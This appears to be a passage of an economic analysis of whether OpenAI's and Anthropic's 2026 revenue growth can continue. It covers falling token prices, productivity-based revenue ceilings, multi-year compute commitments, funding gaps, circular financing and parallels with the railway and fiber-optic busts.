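The reports mostly attribute OpenAI's two flat months to the reception of GPT-6.2. Forlini quotes a prominent tester who "genuinely hated" parts of it and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Forlini also points to competition from Google's Neon model and Amazon's open model, Ergo. These explanations fit November better than October, because GPT-6.2 came out in November, Neon in the last days of that month and Ergo in December.

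Anthropic's growth sped up in October as OpenAI's stalled, whereas saturation across the market should have slowed both. Between August and the end of September, OpenAI added about $10 billion to its run rate and Anthropic about $6 billion. The combined total therefore kept rising by roughly $8–10 billion a month while the lead in new business passed from OpenAI to Anthropic. Customers' opinions of the models moved the same way. Mowshowitz writes that over the summer people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. In August, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported a shift toward OpenAI in Ramp's data.

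Ramp's October figures complicate this account. The share of businesses paying OpenAI held at 40.6 percent, while Anthropic's rose to 44.8 percent. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, gained the most, reaching 6.3 percent. Spending on tokens rose 2.1 percent at OpenAI but only 0.5 percent at Anthropic, in a month when Anthropic's run rate rose 14 percent. Tunguz notes that Ramp misses most large direct contracts and sales through cloud marketplaces. Anthropic's growth may have come from those sales. Ramp's data are better evidence about smaller American businesses than about the labs' total revenue.

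Cheaper open models, which anyone can download and run, have so far taken little revenue directly from the labs. They account for 19 percent of business use but 4 percent of spending, according to Menlo Ventures. Even if all of that use had gone to closed models at their average price, closed-model revenue would be less than a quarter higher. The larger effect may be indirect, through the price cuts OpenAI has made to keep customers.

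Consumer demand is the most likely to saturate. OpenAI said that its run rate from businesses doubled in the third quarter, when its total revenue rose 50 percent. If businesses supplied half the total by the end of that quarter, the rest of OpenAI's revenue, which is mostly consumer subscriptions, grew only about 20 percent. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, and many of the people willing to pay for it probably already do.

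### Falling token prices

Metered revenue is the number of tokens sold times the price of each. If prices fall tenfold in a year, customers have to use thirty times as many tokens for revenue to triple. How fast prices are falling depends on the measure. Phillips reports two indexes of the average price customers pay, one from Ramp and one from the data company Silicon Data. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reports a much steeper fall, 13-fold in a year. The table converts each to a yearly rate.

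| Price trend | Fall over a year | Growth in use needed to triple revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, late February to October 2026 (down 48 percent) | 2.7-fold | 8-fold |
| Silicon Data, late May to October 2026 (down 54 percent) | about 7-fold | about 21-fold |
| Kedrosky | 13-fold | 39-fold |
| Ramp's latest monthly fall (21 percent), if it continued | 17-fold | 51-fold |

Token use by Ramp's customers grew 85-fold between January 2025 and November 2026, or about elevenfold a year. That would be enough to triple revenue on the first row of the table, but not on the others. Spending grew 29-fold over the same period, so for most of that time rising use more than made up for falling prices. Then spending went flat in August and September, the first time Kharazian had seen that happen while use was rising, and it grew only 1.65 percent in October.

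When prices fall, the labs' revenue grows only if use rises by a larger factor than price falls. This is a stronger condition than the Jevons paradox, which optimists often cite and which requires only that total consumption rise as a resource gets cheaper. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use for each 1 percent fall in price. Tunguz puts it at 4.3 on Ramp and 6.8 on OpenRouter, while Kedrosky thinks that OpenRouter's is approaching zero. Neither estimate deserves much weight. Tunguz attributes all the growth in use to falling prices, including any growth that came from better models and new customers. Kedrosky reports that OpenRouter spending is flat, but flat spending during a price fall implies an elasticity of about one. There is still evidence of a recent slowdown, but it does not show that customers have stopped responding to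 price.

A lab can resist falling prices by selling better models. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1, so a customer who moves from Sonnet to Fable pays five times as much per output token. The labs' most capable models took 69.5 percent of Ramp customers' spending in October, up from 67.7 percent a month earlier. This shift could reverse, though. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes companies that made cheaper models the default for their staff because they found them good enough. In *When the Chips Are Down*, the economist Krugman expects this to be a general problem for the labs, since they could lose their returns to rivals, especially Chinese ones, that sell something almost as good for much less.

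The direct damage to Anthropic from price cuts looks modest so far. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimates the cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown 52 percent instead of 47, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown in its growth.

Computing power sets a separate limit. If a lab's computing power triples in a year, its revenue can triple only if each chip earns as much as before. If token prices fall tenfold, each chip then has to produce ten times as many tokens. Smaller models and the reuse of stored text can provide part of that increase. The lab can also move chips from research to customers, but only until research runs short of them. Growth well above threefold would need both, or higher earnings per chip. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter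 to $1.72 in the third, mainly because it rented expensive short-term capacity. Tunguz reports that rents for AI chips rose 48 percent over the past year. Demand for computing power is evidently still strong, but the labs are paying more for chips as token prices fall.

*The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reports an April calculation by the research firm Gartner that the industry's token use would have to grow 50,000- to 100,000-fold by 2030 to cover its data center spending at a 10 percent margin. Over four years, that is 15- to 18-fold a year, which is less extreme than it sounds compared with the elevenfold growth at Ramp's customers.

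### What productivity estimates allow

Customers will not go on paying for AI unless it is worth more to them than it costs. The economist Daron Acemoglu offered a simple way to estimate that value for the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks in the United States within ten years and cut their total cost by 14.4 percent, which gives a gain of 0.66 percent. If the same gain applied to the whole world, which is a generous assumption, it would be worth about $0.7 trillion a year, based on world output of about $110 trillion at market exchange rates.

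That figure is only a rough ceiling on AI revenue, because an AI supplier can take in more than its customer saves. If an AI system does a task for $73 that a company used to pay people $100 to do, the company saves $27 and the supplier takes in $73. Where AI replaces workers, revenue could therefore approach what the task used to cost, which is $2.3 trillion a year for 4.6 percent of the world's $50 trillion in wages. Where AI only helps people work faster, the company still pays most of their wages and the supplier's fee has to come out of the saving, so the lower figure is closer to the real limit.

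Revenue on the fading path, $1.5 trillion at the end of 2030, would exceed the net gain but stay under the looser limit. The tripling path reaches $10.5 trillion, more than four times that limit. But Acemoglu's numbers already look low. If his gain arrived evenly over ten years, it would be worth roughly $180 billion a year by now, and customers already spend nearly that much on generative AI. Either the gain is larger than he expected, or AI is replacing existing spending, or customers are overpaying. *Russell's Teapot* (Storm, 2026) predicts that the overall effect on productivity will disappoint, which would fit the last explanation.

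Anthropic's economists reached a far higher estimate in November 2025. From 100,000 conversations with Claude, they estimated that AI cut the time for a typical task by about 80 percent, not counting time spent checking the work afterwards. They calculated that if businesses everywhere adopted the models of that time over ten years, American labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percent a year. By the end of 2030, halfway through that period, output per worker would be about 9 percent higher. The same output would then need about 8.5 percent less labor, worth $4.3 trillion a year if the estimate held worldwide.

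Even on that estimate, the tripling path would require customers to pay the labs more than twice the value of all the labor that AI had freed. Growth of 2.4 times a year, the slower pace of late 2026, would require them to pay the full value. Not all AI spending comes out of wages, however. Menlo Ventures reports that 55 percent of it comes from new budgets, and that spending has to pay for itself with extra output. Consumers could also pay more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, but even if the labs captured all of that, it would be less than 2 percent of $10.5 trillion.

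Anthropic's estimate assumes that models stay at their late-2025 level, so it measures only the potential effect of wider adoption. Better models could raise the ceiling by taking on more tasks or by creating products that nobody is now paid to make. For revenue to keep tripling through 2030 without exceeding the ceiling, better models would have to raise it quickly, and businesses would have to adopt them in much less than the ten years that both estimates allow.

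## Whether revenue can pay for the planned computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic have already ordered much of the computing power that better models would need. They will have to pay much of the bill even if customers spend less than the labs hope.

### What the labs have promised to buy

In November 2025, when OpenAI's run rate was nearing $20 billion, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, or about $175 billion a year. That total combined deals with Oracle, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and others, not all of them binding. Nvidia, for example, had signed only a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed its chips. By early 2026 the planned investment had shrunk to a $30 billion share purchase, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

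OpenAI has since given investors a different measure, its planned spending on computing through 2030, which was $600 billion in February 2026. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported an increase in July, and *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) cited $856 billion from a presentation that month. The February figure covers fewer years than the earlier $1.4 trillion, so the lower total does not by itself show a retreat. Spread over 2026 to 2030, $856 billion is about $171 billion a year, almost the pace Altman had announced.

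Signed contracts total less than planned spending. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's contracts at $730 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The cancellation terms of most of these contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would owe if its sales fell short.

Anthropic had to disclose more when it sold shares. Its November filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

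AIStockWire counts about $442 billion in contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel. They include at least $276 billion that it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave those three deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. That protects it if a data center opens late, but not if demand falls short.

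Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. The $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract at the end of September would cover about a fifth of what Anthropic has committed to pay over the next twelve months. According to Kahn, Anthropic is offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year deals with minimum spending. Supermarkets also sign long leases without commitments from their shoppers, but unlike a typical supermarket, Anthropic needs its revenue to double by next year to meet its commitments.

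### How much revenue Anthropic's contracts require

Anthropic's computing commitments to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, the company took in about two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio, it would need about $213 billion of revenue a year. That is 2.6 times its October run rate of $81 billion, so one year of tripling would be more than enough.

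The two-to-one ratio of revenue to computing costs covers all of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, including research and the training of new models. It leaves out salaries, marketing and the share of sales that cloud partners keep, so it implies a profit margin below 50 percent. Anthropic also counts the partners' share as revenue, which makes the ratio higher than it would be if that share were subtracted.

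Anthropic's third-quarter results give a rough estimate of the revenue it needs to break even. Revenue was $17.0 billion, computing cost $9.9 billion, and everything else cost $7.7 billion, including a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, other costs were about a third of revenue. If that share stayed the same, Anthropic would need about $1.50 of revenue per dollar of computing to break even. At the average annual level of its computing commitments, that would be $160 billion a year, about twice its October revenue run rate.

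The ratio also changes quickly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic's computing cost per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. It then rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, when short-term capacity made up about half of the computing bill. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the filing's description of such capacity as costing "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Replacing it with multi-year contracts should therefore lower the computing cost per dollar of revenue.

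Averages also hide how soon the bill rises. Third-quarter computing costs annualize to about $39 billion, and the commitments for the following twelve months are $70.7 billion. Some of that may pay for equipment whose cost accountants spread over several years. If all of it counted as an expense at once, these are the growth rates Anthropic would need from its September run rate of about $71 billion:

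| Revenue per dollar of computing | Revenue needed, October 2026 to September 2027 | Growth in run rate over the year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 (about break-even) | $106 billion | 2.1 times |
| $1.61 | $114 billion | 2.4 times, the pace of late 2026 |
| $2.00 | $141 billion | 3.5 times |

After that first year, Anthropic can cover the contracts with much slower revenue growth. If payments rise at a steady rate, they will reach about $146 billion in 2030. Revenue of twice that amount would be $292 billion, which Anthropic could reach by multiplying its revenue by about 1.4 each year from October 2026.

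Anthropic, however, intends to add computing power beyond its present contracts. Based on its deals and announcements, 22V Research (2026) expects its capacity to grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs roughly $10–15 billion a year, so 30 gigawatts would cost $300–450 billion a year, at least twice what the signed contracts seem to require in 2030. For revenue to be twice that cost, it would have to reach $600–900 billion, growing by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 each year.

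Amodei also said that the industry was adding 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and that annual additions were roughly tripling each year, which would bring them to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. A lab that wants to triple its computing bill every year has to triple its revenue, let computing costs grow faster than revenue, or find investors to cover the difference. Anthropic can pay for the computing power it has already contracted for without years of tripling revenue, but it probably needs such growth to keep expanding at that pace.

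### OpenAI's thinner cushion

OpenAI's projected revenue is much lower relative to its computing costs than Anthropic's. OpenAI projects about $840 billion in revenue for 2026 to 2030, slightly less than the $856 billion it plans to spend on computing. It would therefore earn about 98 cents for each dollar of computing, before paying any staff. This comparison is too harsh on OpenAI because it books revenue net of its cloud partners' share. Adding 40 percent, the difference between OpenAI's gross and net figures in September, would raise revenue to about $1.37 per dollar of computing, but the partners' share would then count as a cost.

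OpenAI projects that it will burn $278 billion in cash through 2030, which investors or lenders would have to cover (Shilov, 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*). It expects to burn $45 billion of that in 2026. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is all cash, OpenAI still has to raise roughly $100 billion by 2030, even if revenue goes to plan.

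If OpenAI's revenue from 2027 to 2030 came in 20 percent below projections and it bought the same amount of computing power, it would need another $160 billion. Its revenue run rate in November was already about 20 percent below internal expectations. OpenAI could buy less computing power than it planned, but how much less depends on those undisclosed cancellation terms.

### Why being a year late is enough

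Amodei gave Patel an example of how a lab could ruin itself by ordering too much computing power. The lab expects its revenue to keep growing tenfold a year, from $100 billion at the end of 2026 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, so it orders $1 trillion a year of computing power to start then. With five-year contracts, it would owe $5 trillion. If revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy.

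In this example the lab plans to spend all its revenue on computing, so revenue 20 percent below plan leaves it $200 billion short in the first year, with four more years of bills to come. A delay does more damage, because the bills start when the capacity arrives, even if revenue is late. If a lab expects revenue to multiply by g each year and that revenue comes a year late, it has only 1/g of what it planned on. The table assumes that the lab had planned for a comfortable $2 of revenue per dollar of computing.

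| Growth the lab planned for | Revenue per dollar of computing if growth comes a year late |
|---|---|
| 10 times a year | $0.20 |
| 3 times a year | $0.67 |
| 2 times a year | $1.00 |
| 1.4 times a year | $1.43 |

If revenue reached the forecast level a year late, a lab that had bought computing power for tripled revenue would leave a third of its computing bill unpaid and have no money for staff. A lab that had bought for growth of 1.4 times would lose a little money and could cover the loss from savings. EconoTimes reports that Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. That is prudent if the company has judged the 10th percentile correctly, which is difficult with only a few years of sales.

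A lab that couldn't pay for the computing power it had ordered would not necessarily go bankrupt. Suppliers might accept later payments rather than lose a customer they had built data centers for, especially if they owned shares in it. The lab could also rent out capacity it didn't need, but if demand were lower than expected across the industry, other companies would be trying to do the same and rents would fall.

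### What investors would need to earn

Banks and consultancies have worked backwards, from the money going into data centers to the revenue that would justify it. In November 2025 JPMorgan estimated that a 10 percent return on AI investment through 2030 would take about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely. It compared this to a payment of about $35 a month from every iPhone user. The answer depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. To recover an investment K over n years with a yearly return r, its owner needs each year:

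yearly payment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

JPMorgan expected the build-out to cost over $5 trillion. Earning a 10 percent return on $5 trillion would take about $660 billion a year if everything lasts fifteen years, and $1.3 trillion if it lasts five, before any spending on power or staff. Buildings can last for decades, but *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other gear at around 80 percent of a data center's cost. If the gear lasts five years and the rest lasts twenty, the same return would take about $1.2 trillion a year, so JPMorgan's figure looks low.

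The large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years was more realistic, which would raise the required revenue further. Market prices have not supported his view so far. Chip rents rose over the past year, which would be odd if older chips were becoming worthless.

Bain, a consultancy, estimated in September 2025 that the industry would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. It expected capital expenditure of about $500 billion a year and assumed that companies could sustain this only with revenue four times as large, the ratio cloud companies had in the past. The $2 trillion figure therefore comes from a rule of thumb about what companies can afford, without a calculation of returns.

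In November 2025, HSBC analysts expected OpenAI to spend $792 billion on computing by 2030 and to be $207 billion short of funding. OpenAI raised $110 billion three months later, which would leave a gap of $97 billion, close to the $100 billion implied by the company's own later projections. HSBC's estimate of the gap has held up well, although OpenAI now expects both higher revenue and higher spending.

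PitchBook's more recent *The S-1 expected to price AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic needs $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030, with gross margins of 40 to 50 percent, to justify the $965 billion at which investors valued it in May. Revenue would have to multiply by about 1.5 to 1.6 each year from the October run rate to reach that range. Investors have since valued the company more highly, so justifying its current valuation would take more revenue.

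None of these firms is neutral. JPMorgan earns fees from arranging loans for data centers, Bain advises companies on AI and has a partnership with OpenAI, and HSBC and PitchBook sell research to investors. Still, all of their estimates are far below the $10.5 trillion that tripling would produce. If the two labs' combined revenue followed the fading path to a run rate of $1.5 trillion at the end of 2030, it would exceed even the higher version of JPMorgan's requirement but fall short of Bain's, which covers the whole industry.

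### Cash, shares and debt

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about twice what its commitments require in the following year. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports.

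Anthropic raised more money through its November listing. The terms were 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise up to $64 billion, plus a separate placement of $26 billion. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* also provides for sales by existing shareholders, whose proceeds would not go to the company. By December 4 the shares were trading 45 percent above their offer price, so Anthropic could probably sell more on good terms.

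OpenAI is having a harder time. Forlini reports that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought. It plans to list its shares in 2027. In 2025 it took in $13.1 billion and spent $34 billion, with close to half of that spending going to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The difficulty completing the round matters because OpenAI's plan depends on raising several times as much.

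The suppliers carry much of the debt. Oracle has $638 billion of contracted future sales, nearly half of them to OpenAI, and has to build the data centers before it collects the money. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* that Oracle's free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion and that it plans to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, had free cash flow of minus $5.7 billion in one quarter. Its shares fell 12 percent on the day Forlini reported OpenAI's slowdown. If a lab cannot pay, lenders to companies like these may lose money before the lab's own investors do.

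### Circular financing

Suppliers also fund some of their own sales by investing in customers that spend the money on the suppliers' products. Amazon's deal with OpenAI is an example of this circular financing.

1. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, part of the $110 billion announced in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).
2. OpenAI expanded its contract with Amazon's cloud business to $138 billion over eight years, including 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips.
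3. As Amazon delivers the capacity, OpenAI pays for it, and Amazon records the payments as cloud revenue. At an even pace of about $17 billion a year, Amazon's investment would cover nearly three years of them.
4. Amazon holds OpenAI shares. If other investors later pay a higher price for such shares, it can record a gain.

Amazon, which sells computing power to Anthropic, has already recorded a gain of this kind on its stake in the company. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Amazon as reporting an upward adjustment of about $50.5 billion in one quarter.

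The OpenAI deal can make demand for Amazon's cloud look stronger than it is. It does not directly increase OpenAI's revenue, because Amazon's $50 billion pays for shares. Money that a law firm pays for ChatGPT comes from outside the deal. The investment also covers only 36 percent of the contract, so OpenAI has to get the rest from customers or other investors. Circular financing therefore cannot explain the labs' revenue growth from $30 billion to about $130 billion in 2026.

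Some of the investors' money may still reach the labs' revenue indirectly. It lets a lab sell below cost, so customers buy more than they would at full cost. Many heavy users are start-ups that depend on venture capital, so a fall in enthusiasm for AI would hurt both the labs' funding and their customers. The labs' investors also buy from them. Microsoft, for example, has invested in both labs and uses their models in its products. Sacra reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but without their names it is impossible to say how much came from companies that also own Anthropic shares.

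### When demand grows and investors lose anyway

Strong demand would not guarantee a good return. During Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, passenger numbers more than doubled between the middle of the decade and 1850, but railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value over roughly the same period. Companies had built competing lines at high cost, and the extra passengers did not bring in enough revenue to reward investors.

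Telecoms companies laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Internet traffic was roughly doubling every year, and it kept growing quickly after the crash, but many companies had laid cable for the same traffic while better equipment let each fiber carry far more data. Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Part of the loss came from bad forecasts, since some in the industry had claimed that traffic was doubling every hundred days. The rest came from oversupply, which is also a risk for AI because each new generation of chips produces more tokens per dollar.

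Investors can also lose money by paying too much for a successful company. Cisco, which made much of the equipment behind the dot-com boom, roughly tripled its yearly sales between 2000 and 2025. Anyone who bought its shares at their peak in March 2000 had to wait until December 2025 for the price to recover.

Several industry leaders made this distinction in 2025. In August, Altman said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI but that the technology was extremely important. In October, Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, described an "industrial bubble" in which investors would fund bad ideas along with good ones but society would keep the inventions. In November, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said he saw "elements of irrationality." The labs' growth in 2026 does not prove them wrong, because they were talking about what investors were paying, not whether people would use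 AI.

Bezos's reassurance applies less well to data centers than to railways or fiber. Track and cable stayed useful for decades, so later owners could buy them cheaply and wait for traffic to grow. An AI chip installed in 2027 may be near the end of its useful life by 2032. If demand arrives five years late, the buildings and power connections will still be worth something, but someone will have to replace most of the expensive equipment.
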